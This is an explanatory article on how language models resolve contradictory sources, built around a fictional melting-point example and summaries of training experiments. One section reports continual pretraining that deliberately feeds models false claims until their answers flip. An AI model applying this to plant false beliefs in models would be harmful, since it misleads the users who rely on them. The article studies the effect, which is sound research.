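# How trained models should judge between conflicting bodies of reported evidence

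## The problem, and an example with numbers

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text. Its developers train it on an enormous collection of documents, adjusting it until it assigns high probability to the words that come next. Much of what it can later tell a user about chemistry, history or tennis comes from this training. But, as Krestnikov (2026) notes in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, "the same question receives contradictory answers in different documents". The worry is that a model trained on all of them will assign the most probability to the answer that most of the documents give, whether or not it is right.

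Even carefully edited text contains contradictions. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, drew 700 single facts at random from the English Wikipedia and used a search tool to look for contradicting statements elsewhere in it. The tool flagged 44 of the facts, and human checkers confirmed 23. That is 3.3%, with a 99% confidence interval from 1.6% to 5.0%, and it is a lower bound because the tool can miss contradictions. In a separate collection of 331 confirmed contradictions, 54.7% were numerical, and 42% of those were off by one, often in a year. One table dated the creation of a French dukedom to 1492, the year the duke was born, although he received it in 1515. Developers train models on Wikipedia, and finished systems also look things up in it, so a model can encounter the same error in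 both training and use.

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, took questions that earlier annotators had labelled unambiguous, fetched up to ten Google results for each, and asked people whether different pages led to different answers. Two pages counted as conflicting if a reader of each alone would answer differently, even if neither strictly contradicted the other. About 25% of the questions had conflicting pages, and these had an average of 2.47 distinct answers each. For example, pages returned for a question about the release date of Kendrick Lamar's first album supported July 2011, June 2003 and the end of the 2010s. When the annotators had to pick the correct answer from such a set, the reason they gave most often was that most of the pages supported it, so people as well as models tend to go with the majority.

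Little of this disagreement comes from deliberate deception. In *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), 297 of 458 search queries returned conflicting results, a high share that reflects how the researchers selected the queries. Annotators attributed only five of the conflicts to misinformation. The rest involved outdated pages, differing opinions, or partial answers that a reader has to combine.

### Stored knowledge and text in the prompt

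Contradictory documents reach a model at two quite different moments, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

The earlier moment is training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides it into stages. In pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months to give it a broad base of information. Later training, called post-training, refines the model on smaller and more selected material, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a program can check. Both stages change the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it.

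When someone later uses the model, they type a prompt and the model continues it, ordinarily without any change to its weights. Many systems first run a search and paste the documents they find into the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. A model therefore draws on both knowledge stored in its weights (parametric knowledge) and text in the prompt (contextual knowledge).

Suppose ten documents disagree about one fact. If all ten are in a prompt, often with web addresses and dates attached, the model can compare them. In pretraining, the model processes each one separately, among billions of others, and each shifts the weights slightly. Afterwards the weights contain no list of which documents gave which value, or of where each document got it. Developers do filter out duplicate documents before training, but eight pages that copy one number into eight different paragraphs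 don't count as duplicates.

Researchers have built test cases for each situation. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) tests contradictions inside stored knowledge, using pairs of biographies that differ in only one detail, such as the person's university. The researchers continue a model's pretraining on a mixture that contains both versions, then give it a sentence that stops just before the university's name. *ConflictScore* (2026) deals with contradictions among supplied documents, and counts a claim as conflicting when at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. Stored knowledge can also conflict with the prompt, for example when a fact has changed since training. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), Schuster, Gautam and Markert list names shared by several people or things, outdated pages, and false or misleading pages among the reasons retrieved documents disagree.

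In each of these situations the model must, in effect, choose, because the probabilities it assigns to the possible continuations of a sentence add up to one. If the sentence so far is "The compound melts at", raising the probability of "152" lowers the combined probability of "154" and all the other continuations by the same amount. When the model writes its answer, it produces one continuation. Training therefore settles contradictions, well or badly, even if nobody programs a rule for doing so. A model can also write that sources differ and give both figures, but that sentence competes with the other continuations and appears only if training or the prompt has made it likely enough.

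### Ten documents on one melting point

In a fictional example, ten documents give the melting point of a compound. Eight of them give 152.0 °C, all copied from a 1931 handbook. The other two describe separate modern measurements. The true value is 154.0 °C.

| Documents | Melting point (°C) | Standard uncertainty (°C) | Where the value came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 152.0 | 0.5 | one value in a 1931 handbook |
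| 9 | 154.1 | 0.2 | a modern measurement |
| 10 | 153.9 | 0.3 | a separate modern measurement |

A *report* is one document's statement of a value or claim. An *independent origin* is a separate act of measurement or observation from which one or more reports come. The example has ten reports and three independent origins. The *provenance* of the reports is the record of who measured and who copied from whom.

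The column of uncertainties shows how widely each result might scatter, not the most it could be wrong by. *TN 1297* (1994), the guide to measurement uncertainty from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines error as the result of a measurement minus the value of the thing measured. In practice nobody can calculate that difference, because nobody knows the true value. A laboratory can instead state a *standard uncertainty*, which NIST defines as an estimated standard deviation, a measure of how widely the result might plausibly scatter. If the scatter follows the usual bell curve, NIST puts the confidence that the true value lies within one standard uncertainty of the result at about 68%. For the handbook value, that interval runs from 151.5 to 152.5.

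Because the example gives the true value, we can calculate each result's error. The modern results are off by +0.1 and −0.1, well within their stated uncertainties. The handbook value is off by −2.0, four times its standard uncertainty. If errors follow a bell curve, one at least that large in either direction happens about once in 16,000 measurements, so chance is a poor explanation. Something pushed the 1931 result downward, and the stated uncertainty of 0.5 did not account for it.

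Metrologists, who study measurement, call such a push *systematic error*. It is the gap between the true value and the average that infinitely many repetitions under the same conditions would give. *Random error* varies from one repetition to the next and averages away over enough of them. A chemist who melts a second and a third portion from the same impure bottle will get much the same low reading each time, so the average of the three will also be low.

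Impurity is the most likely explanation for the handbook value. LibreTexts' *Uses of Melting Points*, a chapter of an online chemistry textbook, gives measurements for deliberately contaminated benzoic acid. The pure acid melts at 120–122 °C. With 5% of another compound mixed in, it melts at 114–121 °C, and with 10%, at 109–120 °C. According to the University of Rhode Island's guide to the melting-point apparatus, even a small amount of impurity lowers the melting point by a few degrees. If the 1931 chemist's sample was slightly less pure than he or she believed, that would explain why the handbook value is two degrees too low.

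Real collections of melting points are messier than the example. Tetko, Lowe and Williams (2016), in *The development of models to predict melting and pyrolysis point data*, extracted about 670,000 pairs of compound and melting point from US patents and patent applications. They removed 366,532 as duplicates because the reported values lay within 1 °C of each other. They acknowledge that this rule also removed some separate experiments that happened to agree. They estimated a spread (one standard deviation) of 38 °C from the remaining repeated values, or 35 °C after correcting for the agreeing experiments they had removed. The spread includes errors in extracting data from the patents as well as experimental errors. The two-degree disagreement in the example is deliberately small by comparison, so that every value looks credible.

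The chemist Jean-Claude Bradley, who assembled open collections of such data, found an extreme case. *The quest to determine the melting point of 4-benzyltoluene* (Bradley, 2011) reports published values from −30 °C to 125 °C. Bradley and a colleague, Evan Curtin, bought a bottle of the compound. It was liquid when they opened it, which ruled out the values of 98.5 °C and 125 °C. After two days in a freezer at −15 °C it was still liquid, so they also ruled out every other value above that. Only −30 °C was left, which Bradley could not have predicted from the published values alone. He adopted it as a default until someone did a better experiment.

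The majority of reports can also be right. Bradley (2011), in *Validating Melting Point Data from Alfa Aesar, EPI and MDPI*, noticed that a supplier's catalogue listed the melting point of ethanol, one of the best-studied organic compounds, as −130 °C, while the other values clustered around −114 °C. The outlier was wrong, and counting reports gave the right answer. Bradley held that a measurement's usefulness depends more on the details one can recover by tracing its provenance than on where it was published. He also conceded that melting points often come without these details, and that one then has to collect more reports until they converge.

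### Two questions and three possible outcomes

The 152.0 °C figure is a *majority error*, a false claim that most of the reports on a question make. Does a model trained only to predict such documents end up favouring the majority error, giving it more probability than the true answer, simply because more documents contain it? Or does this happen only under certain conditions, for example when the errors follow a pattern, or when nothing in the surrounding text distinguishes a copied figure from a measured one? A useful baseline is *frequency matching*, in which a model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the training documents, which is 0.8 for 152.0 °C. A model that gave 152.0 °C a lower probability would be discounting the copies in some way, and one that gave it a higher probability would be giving them too much weight.

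The other, practical question is what procedure would do better. A fair procedure can use only what a reader of the ten documents could find out, which excludes the true value. It should give an answer near 154.0 for the melting point without overturning the majority on ethanol. The values in the table's second column are not enough to do this. They are 152.0 eight times, 154.1 once and 153.9 once, and the same ten numbers could have come from eight careful laboratories that agreed with each other and two that shared a badly calibrated thermometer. In that case, 152.0 would be the better answer.

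Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, which discusses data that software extracts from scientific papers. Correct values outvote an isolated error, but an error that spreads through citations can become the majority. No purely statistical test can then distinguish it from the truth. In their view, it can still be caught by tracing its provenance or by showing that it violates a physical law.

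"Better" also depends on what the answer is supposed to look like, and there are three possibilities.

*Choosing a value* means the model picks one of the reported answers and drops the others. This suits questions whose answers cannot both be true and have no sensible midpoint, such as whether a regulator approved a drug.

*Combining values* means calculating a new figure, with its own uncertainty, from several reports. It suits repeated measurements of a single quantity, and the result may be a number that no document contains. Combining the two modern melting points makes sense because nothing suggests that either is faulty, and each adds some information the other lacks. Whether to include the handbook value, and how much weight to give it, is a separate question.

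*Reporting the disagreement* means telling the user what the competing answers are and, where possible, why they differ. For the melting point, a good answer would mention that the widespread figure of 152.0 goes back to one handbook, and that two later measurements were about two degrees higher. Sometimes this is the only correct response, because the reports are all true. Bradley came across a compound, 2-butylbiphenyl, with two melting points, one for each of two crystal forms, so a model would be wrong to pick one or average them.

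Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a similar division to test models in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*. They expect one correct answer when the conflict comes from misinformation, faulty reasoning or the passage of time, and a balanced summary that keeps the differences visible when it comes from differing perspectives, shared names or different levels of detail. Their scheme has no separate category for combining evidence, which is understandable in a test made mostly of words, but conflicting measurements require one.

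Research agents, programs that search the web and write up what they find, may need all three in a single task. *DRNOISE* (2026) describes them working with original records and spreadsheets mixed with redundant summaries, outdated reports and speculation. One way to fail there is to use none of the three and merge conflicting sources into a single conclusion without mentioning the conflict, which *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) calls "source blending". The paper does not count it as a conflict when one source merely has more detail than another or words the same fact differently, so an eleventh document that gave the melting point as "about 154" would be no reason to tell the user that experts disagree.

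## What a predictive model learns from documents that contradict each other

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to lower the *cross-entropy loss*. At each point in a training document, the model gives a probability to every possible continuation. The loss at that point is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the document's own continuation, whether or not the document is correct. The loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22, if that probability was 0.8 and about 2.30 if it was 0.1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

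### Why the lowest loss means matching frequencies

Suppose each of the ten melting-point documents contains the words "The compound melts at", followed by its figure. Write *a*, *b* and *c* for the probabilities that a model gives to 152.0, 154.1 and 153.9 after those words. Eight documents each have a loss of −ln *a*, one has −ln *b* and one has −ln *c*, so the average loss is

L = −(0.8 ln *a* + 0.1 ln *b* + 0.1 ln *c*)

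At the minimum, *a*, *b* and *c* share all the probability, so raising one means lowering another. Moving a tiny amount of probability ε from 154.1 to 152.0 reduces the loss by 0.8ε/*a* through the first term and increases it by 0.1ε/*b* through the second. While these two amounts differ, moving some probability in one direction or the other lowers the loss. At the minimum they are equal, and the same goes for 153.9, so

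0.8/*a* = 0.1/*b* = 0.1/*c*

The three probabilities are therefore in the proportion 8:1:1, and since they add up to one, they are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The same argument works for any number of answers and any shares, so for a fixed prompt, frequency matching always gives the lowest loss.

| Probability of 152.0 | Probability of 154.1 | Probability of 153.9 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
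| 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 2.00 |

A model that favoured the modern measurements, as in the last row, would have about three times the minimum loss, and further training would push it back towards the handbook. Too much confidence in the handbook also raises the loss. A model at the minimum loss gives no probability to the true value, 154.0, because no document contains it.

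How often a user sees the error depends on how the system picks an answer. If it samples answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, it gives 152.0 eight times in ten. If it always takes the likeliest answer, it gives 152.0 every time. Many systems use a setting called temperature to get something in between. At a temperature of 0.5, the system squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, so 152.0 comes up 97% of the time.

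Asking repeatedly and taking a vote doesn't help either. With five samples, 152.0 is the majority answer about 94% of the time. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* (2026) tested voting among different models and among repeated answers from one model, on question-answering and forecasting tasks. Voting usually did not make the answers more truthful, and in many cases the models made the same mistakes.

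In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) start from the same loss. They point out that the best possible base model, one with only pretraining, would match the distribution of its training text exactly, though training it would take a prohibitive amount of data. They expect base models to repeat some of the factual errors in that text.

It is hard to check how closely a large model comes to this ideal, because nobody can count how often every continuation follows every prompt in trillions of words. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) treats an approximate match as a working hypothesis and tests it indirectly, through overall word frequencies. Small experiments allow a closer look. *Where Knowledge Collides* compared each model trained on the conflicting biographies with one trained without the contradictions, and decoded the prediction forming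 at each layer. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the two models became steadily more certain together until about layer 40. After that, the comparison model settled on one answer, while the model with conflicting training spread probability over competing ones. The other three models tested showed the same pattern. Contradictory training therefore left both versions in the weights, as frequency matching would predict, although the experiment did not vary how often each version appeared.

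### What the derivation leaves out

The derivation assumes a model can set the probabilities for each prompt separately and exactly. Real models have a limited number of weights and use the same ones for every prompt.

Limited capacity can prevent a model from learning a fact at all. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 70 million parameters on a mix of web text and biographies of 320,000 fictional people. When the biographies made up a quarter of the training text or less, the model could reproduce almost none of their facts, and longer training barely helped. At a share of 20%, it recalled almost nothing even after training on each biography about 3,000 times. Above roughly 30%, its recall began to climb. Their proposed explanation is that overall loss is lowest when a model uses its limited capacity where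 it reduces loss most, which for a small model was on the web text. Larger models crossed the threshold at lower shares.

That experiment shows that frequency matching isn't guaranteed even for a fact repeated thousands of times. It included no contradictions, so it doesn't show what happens to a minority answer. A small model trained on ten documents about an obscure compound might learn neither of the reported melting points, 152.0 and 154.1, and instead produce a typical-looking one.

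Because a model uses the same weights to answer different questions, what it learns from one also affects its answers to others. If many documents contain correct multiplications, a model can learn to multiply, and that skill can help it with a problem that most documents get wrong. It can't learn birthdays this way, because knowing a thousand of them tells you nothing about the next. Kalai and colleagues prove a result about such arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect a base model to make up birthdays at least 20% of the time.

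Melting points lie between the two. Chemists can predict them only roughly from a compound's structure. The patent data described in the previous section had a spread of about 35 °C between repeated values for the same compound, so a pattern learned from data like that would be far too coarse to favour 154 over 152.

The third simplification is the fixed prompt. In real documents, the words before the figure vary. If the figure follows "Our measurements give a melting point of" in the two modern papers and "The compound melts at" in the eight copies, a model can learn a different distribution for each wording, and frequency matching then applies separately within each. Some of these differences reveal the kind of source, and models can learn to use them. Wording also matters when the prompt includes a document. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) compared 31 models and found that the phrasing of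 a question, or even the addition of unrelated prose, can substantially change how far a model relies on memorised facts instead of the text in its prompt.

One answer can also take many forms, such as "154.1 °C" and "a melting point of 154.1 degrees". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's probabilities are still reliable when such forms are counted as one answer. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the size of the largest group with how often it was correct. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. For example, on questions where the largest group held 70% of the samples, it was correct about 70% of the time. Reinforcement learning to follow instructions broke this calibration, as did having the model write out its reasoning before answering.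 The derivation may therefore not describe finished chatbots.

A well-calibrated model can still repeat an error made by the majority of its sources, because calibration is averaged over many questions. The model can give 80% to the handbook's 152.0 as long as about four in five of the answers it gives 80% to are right.

### Random errors and coherent errors

Sharing weights across questions could in principle favour the truth, because correct answers to many problems may follow from one rule, while each mistake is different. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*. The revised version, *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, replaced the main measurement and reached more modest conclusions.

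The experiments use arithmetic, factorising, equations and calculus, because a program can check every solution. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch that read text one character at a time. In the main experiment, each of 5,000 problems appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that matched these frequencies would give the correct solution half the probability. The two conditions differed only in the type of error.

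*Random errors* were single plausible slips at a random step, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11. *Coherent errors* are false claims that come from the same rule or origin. Here they came from applying a false rule to every problem of a type, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c. The eight copies of the handbook figure are also a coherent error by this definition, because they share an origin.

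For each problem, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced, then calculated the correct solution's share of the total probability the model gave to the correct and wrong solutions. With random errors, this share was 59.0% in the largest main model (86 million parameters), compared with 50% for frequency matching. It was 59.4% with a second training set, in which each problem appeared with only one solution and half of the solutions were wrong. So the model gave correct solutions about nine percentage points more probability than their share of the documents.

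With coherent errors, this advantage disappeared. On the second set of data, the share was 50.1% at 86 million parameters. On the first, it ranged from 46.7% to 49.3% across model sizes once Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. Length matters because shorter texts tend to get a higher probability, and the coherent errors were slightly shorter. The one exception was the simplest rule in a separate experiment on how complicated a false rule is. With that rule, the share was above 50% at every size and reached 55.6% at 86 million parameters. The rule corrupted the problems differently from the main rules, and Krestnikov leaves open which of its properties made the difference.

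Below 86 million parameters, the two sets of data give different results for random errors. On the first, the correct solution's share was only 18.6%, 31.6% and 44.1% in the three smaller models. The shares are low because small models are bad at mathematics and give some probability to many wrong solutions that a better model would rule out, not because they favour falsehoods. In a similar test, a 3.5-million-parameter model trained only on correct solutions still gave them just 64.1%, while the 86-million-parameter model gave them 99.7%.

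The difference between the two kinds of error matters most when errors are in the majority. Krestnikov trained 86-million-parameter models on data with either two or four random errors for every correct solution. The models gave the correct solution 44.9% of the probability with two errors and 36.1% with four, while frequency matching would have given it 33.3% and 20%. With four errors, the remaining 64% was divided among about eight possible wrong answers per problem, so the correct answer could easily still be the most likely.

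When 60% of the training solutions followed the coherent false rule, a 3.5-million-parameter model gave the false answer more probability than the correct one in 72% of test pairs. At 80%, the handbook's share of the melting-point documents, it did so in 90% of pairs. These percentages count how often the false answer was more probable, not how much probability it got. A model that matched the training frequencies exactly would favor the false answer in every pair at both 60% and 80%, so the results don't show that this model exaggerated the majority. Krestnikov ran this comparison only on the smallest model.

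### Errors that vary but follow a pattern

Random errors are more varied than coherent ones, and the model can't predict which one will appear. To separate variety from unpredictability, Krestnikov designed wrong answers that were varied but predictable. Each wrong answer to a multiplication problem was the correct product plus one of ten fixed offsets, determined by the last digit of one of the numbers in the problem. A person glancing at a few examples would see assorted mistakes, but a model could learn the pattern.

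The tests used models of up to 3.08 billion parameters and problems that had not appeared in training. The table gives the correct answer's share of the probability. Frequency matching would give 50% or very slightly more.

| Errors in training | 418 million | 474 million | 1.12 billion | 2.16 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| One false rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
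| Varied but predictable | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |

When the offset depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share returned to about 49%. When it depended on all the numbers in the problem, no model learned the pattern, and the share rose to 53–56%, much as with random errors. The truth therefore has an advantage only when the errors are unpredictable as well as varied.

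The shares below 50% could mean that the models shifted towards the false system, or only that they became less sure of the correct product, and the saved data are not enough to tell which. In the 474-million-parameter model, the correct answer still had 65.1% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that fit the pattern. The rest of the loss came from probability given to other wrong answers on the list.

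### How comparing with one wrong answer exaggerates the effect

The first version of Krestnikov's work reported a much stronger preference for truth because it compared the correct solution with only one wrong one. A model that matched frequencies perfectly and had no preference for truth might give the correct answer a probability of 50% and each of ten wrong answers 5%. In a comparison with any one wrong answer, the correct answer would be more likely on every problem and would have 91% of the pair's combined probability. The model would look strongly biased towards truth only because the test ignored the other nine wrong answers.

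At 86 million parameters, the pairwise comparison gives 77.6% and the full list gives 59.0%. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. In a second experiment, using the smallest model, Krestnikov increased the number of competing false rules from one to ten. The proportion of pairs in which the correct answer beat one wrong answer rose from 46.6% to 88.3%, but the correct answer's share of the total probability fell from 47.9% to 38.7%.

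As a result, Krestnikov withdrew the earlier claims that the truth's advantage grows steadily as the false system becomes more complicated to describe, that coherent errors push the correct answer below chance, and that the advantage appears at every model size. The difference in length explained the below-chance result. Krestnikov still regards compression, the idea that training favours whatever allows the shortest description of the data, as a possible interpretation, but the experiments do not measure it.

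Models with 86 million parameters solved 52.8% of problems when trained on random errors and 35.5% when trained on coherent errors, always choosing the most likely next character. Some of that gap may exist because random errors split their probability among many answers, which leaves the correct answer as the most likely one.

In the melting-point example, splitting favors the wrong value, because copies of a handbook agree to the last digit while separate measurements vary slightly. Suppose only three documents copied 152.0, and seven laboratories reported 153.7, 153.8, 153.9, 154.0, 154.1, 154.2 and 154.3. Frequency matching gives the handbook's figure 30% and each measurement 10%, so 152.0 is the most likely single figure even though 70% of the documents put the melting point within 0.3 °C of 154.0. Grouping similar values before choosing would solve this version of the problem, but it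 would not help in the original example, where the two modern values together have only 20%.

All of this evidence comes from models much smaller than commercial ones and trained mostly on synthetic mathematics, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial systems. The type of network may also matter. A 413-million-parameter model of the older GPT-2 design gave correct answers only 51.2% of the time against random errors, while a newer design of nearly the same size did so 56.8% of the time. Krestnikov also tried Wikipedia paragraphs with names and other details swapped. When the swaps were consistent, models did not favour the true version. Krestnikov draws no conclusion from the random swaps because there were too many possible false paragraphs to list.

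### Repeating falsehoods to a model that already knows the answer

Krestnikov's models were trained on true and false solutions together from the start. Developers also update existing models by training them further on new text (continual pretraining). A model may then be trained on a false claim after it has already learned the correct answer. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) studied this in *Layer of Truth*, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

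The researchers chose 52 well-established facts and paired each with a plausible false alternative, such as the claim that the tiger, not the cheetah, is the fastest-running animal. They had each version written in the styles of encyclopaedias, news reports, forums, social media and academic papers. The further training used only these texts, and the researchers varied the dose, meaning the proportion of texts that gave the false version.

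| Texts giving the false version | Answers giving the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, up to about 64% |

At every dose, typically 25–35% of the answers matched neither version. As the dose increased, false answers mostly replaced correct ones, and the models did not become noticeably more hesitant. In the 3-billion-parameter model at the 10% dose, 8% of answers were false and 64% were correct. Of the answers that matched either version, about 11% were false, close to what frequency matching predicts.

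That agreement may be partly a coincidence of averaging, because an average over questions can follow the dose even if the probabilities for individual questions do not. Answers tended to stay the same for long stretches of training and then flip quickly, and some facts flipped far more readily than others. Surprisingly, concrete and commonly mentioned facts shifted more than specialised ones.

A 2025 conference abstract for the project, also titled *Layer of Truth*, reported that flips happened with minimal exposure to falsehoods. The later figures only partly support this. When every text was false, a shift became visible after about 1,000 of roughly 12,000 training steps, but when 10% were false, most answers never flipped. The training was also far more concentrated than an ordinary update, in which statements about any one fact are a tiny fraction of the text. It also sharply lowered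 the models' scores on a test of common sense.

The altered models had not entirely lost the correct answers. Their predictions usually shifted towards the false answer only in the last layers, and *Where Knowledge Collides* also located its conflicts there. Churina and colleagues copied the internal state of an unaltered model into an altered one at a single point, which restored the correct answer in up to 56.8% of cases. The altered models could also produce justifications for their false answers, such as that helium's atomic number is 4 "because it has 4 protons in its nucleus" (it has two). When the researchers asked in Russian about falsehoods the models had been trained on in English, correct answers also became rarer, but the answers that replaced them were more often unclear than false.

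### When a majority error survives training

For the melting point, nearly everything favours the handbook. Its eight copies all give the same figure, so their probability isn't split among different figures, as it would be with random errors. If those eight documents had each contained a different misprint, every figure would have a probability of 10%. Rounding to the nearest degree would then give 154 a probability of 20%, which could make it the most probable answer even though most of the documents were wrong.

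A model is also more likely to reproduce a majority error when nothing else it has learned contradicts the error. In arithmetic, thousands of correct sums can make the model less likely to reproduce an unpredictable mistake. Little other knowledge helps correct a compound's exact melting point, and a model that read many handbook values for impure samples might even learn their bias as a pattern. Krestnikov's results suggest that the model would not filter out such a pattern.

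Later training can remove an error or bring it back. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces some errors copied from the training text, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Many people recognise those errors. Post-training is less likely to fix a wrong melting point for a little-known compound, because somebody would first have to notice it. If a developer later updates the model on web pages that all copy the handbook, the Qwen experiments suggest that the model could switch from even a correct answer to the handbook's.

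The majority is still a reasonable guide in general. With ethanol, where most sources are right, the same loss leads to the right answer. It goes wrong on the melting point because it counts eight copies as eight pieces of evidence. If the eight copies together had the weight of one document, each of the three figures would get a third of the probability, and the two modern measurements would together outweigh the handbook by two to one.

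## Which sources models learn to trust without being told

A developer would not need to tell a model that copies deserve less weight if the model reliably learned which kinds of text to trust. Features such as a formal style, a description of a laboratory method or careless spelling reflect a text's source and help predict what it will claim. A model that predicts well should therefore learn these features, and it might also learn which ones accompany claims that the rest of the data supports.

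### How a reliable minority could win

Suppose the two modern melting-point papers describe a purified sample and a calibrated thermometer before giving the melting point, while the eight copies are bare entries in data tables. A model that uses this difference can give 152.0 a probability of 1 in a data table, and split its probability evenly between 154.1 and 153.9 after a description of an experiment. Its average loss is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × ln 2, or about 0.14, compared with 0.64 for a model that ignores the difference and matches the overall frequencies. Pretraining therefore rewards attention to sources, even though no label marks which source is better.

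That alone doesn't determine the model's answer to a user, because a bare question looks like neither kind of document. The answer also depends on *q*, the weight that the model puts on the careful kind when it continues such a question. The model gives 152.0 a probability of 1 − *q*, and each modern value *q*/2. If *q* is 0.2, the careful documents' share of the ten, the model matches the frequencies again. If *q* is above two thirds, each modern value is more probable than 152.0, despite the eight copies.

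Two things could raise *q*. First, papers on thousands of other compounds also describe purified samples, so a model can learn about this kind of source from all of them. If the figures in such papers usually fit what other documents imply, the model can treat signs of careful measurement as evidence that a claim will agree with them. Second, rewards for correct answers in post-training may then push the model towards answering as careful sources do, even about compounds that nobody checked.

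In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) define a truthful persona as a group of writers who tend to be truthful and whose texts share recognisable features. To look for one, they took Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, and fine-tuned it (trained it further on a small dataset) on true answers to some of the questions in TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions. On the remaining, factually unrelated questions, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automated judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human judges. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia questions instead lowered the automated score to 24%. Learning that blood type has no influence on personality teaches a model nothing about climate, so they concluded that the training had activated a distinction between truthful and untruthful writers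 that was already present in the model.

The paper acknowledges that "no" is often the right answer on TruthfulQA, which weakens the evidence because a model could learn to favor that answer. On a second set of misconceptions, the gain was only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

They also trained small networks from scratch on equations by four invented authors. Every operator had two possible meanings, and the researchers chose one at random to call true. Two of the authors used the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every operator, and the other two at most 20% of the time. A simple classifier could predict from the network's internal state whether the coming answer would be "true". Prediction was harder when each author was right about a different set of operators, so that no group of generally truthful authors existed. But because the two groups in the first setup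 were mirror images, the network could learn from the data that there were two groups and could not learn which one was correct.

### Experiments with invented sources, 2023 and 2024

Three early studies tested whether fine-tuning can teach a model to favour one source. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) used two fictitious outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which described the same 60 invented chatbots differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included an unattributed description that matched one outlet's. The researchers varied how often these descriptions matched TechNews's, fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and asked it about the other 20 chatbots.

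| Unattributed descriptions that matched TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 100% | 98% |

The model had learned from 40 cases which outlet to follow on the other 20. The jump from 75% to 92% may not show more than frequency matching, because a model that matches frequencies can produce such a jump when a test records only its most likely answer. The model also only had to recall a description. When Berglund and colleagues asked it to behave like the chatbot that the more reliable outlet described, early results were inconclusive.

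Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, used meaningless tags in place of source names. They took facts about 4,000 famous people, replaced most of the names with random aliases, and fine-tuned the language model Pythia-2.8B on questions and answers about them. Separate texts defined the aliases, and each definition began with one of two six-character tags. Definitions with the first tag always matched the answers, so if an alias was defined as Cleopatra, the answers described a queen, while definitions with the second tag never matched.

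In a second stage, the researchers trained the model only on definitions of new aliases, with no questions to show which were right. The model later answered questions about these aliases better if their definitions had carried the first tag. The differences were small but consistent over 20 repetitions. The model predicted the definitions equally well with either tag, but the tag changed how much the model used a statement when answering other questions. The researchers call this *implicit meta-learning* because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text.

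Their tentative explanation is that, after the first stage, training on a definition with the reliable tag shifted the model's weights in a direction closer to the one that would help with questions about that alias. The researchers measured this alignment but could not say what causes it. They also could not explain why, in one test, definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen did better than those with the reliable one.

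Real sources differ more in style than in tags. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and wrote conflicting biographies of each, with five texts in one style giving one set of facts and five in another style giving a different set. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and measured how often it gave higher probability to the facts from one style. The model favored newspaper style over novel style in 63.9% of comparisons and over social media style in 60.7%. It favored newspapers and scientific reports about equally, and preferred correct spelling to poor spelling in 59.5% of comparisons. The preference for newspapers over novels was strong for birth dates (80.1%) and slight for employers (55.0%). It persisted when the test sentences sounded like a novel, so the model wasn't just matching styles.

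Li and colleagues propose that a model comes to prefer newspapers because it learns during pretraining which features go with claims that agree with other text. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers that gave contradictory biographies of the same people. For some of these people, they added unattributed biographies that agreed with one group or the other. The remaining people had only one biography from each group. When the two groups had equal support, the model showed almost no preference between their biographies of the remaining people. The more the support favoured one group, the more the model preferred that group's biographies of the remaining people too. The model could even learn to prefer issues of a single newspaper numbered below 1,000 when those had more support than later ones.

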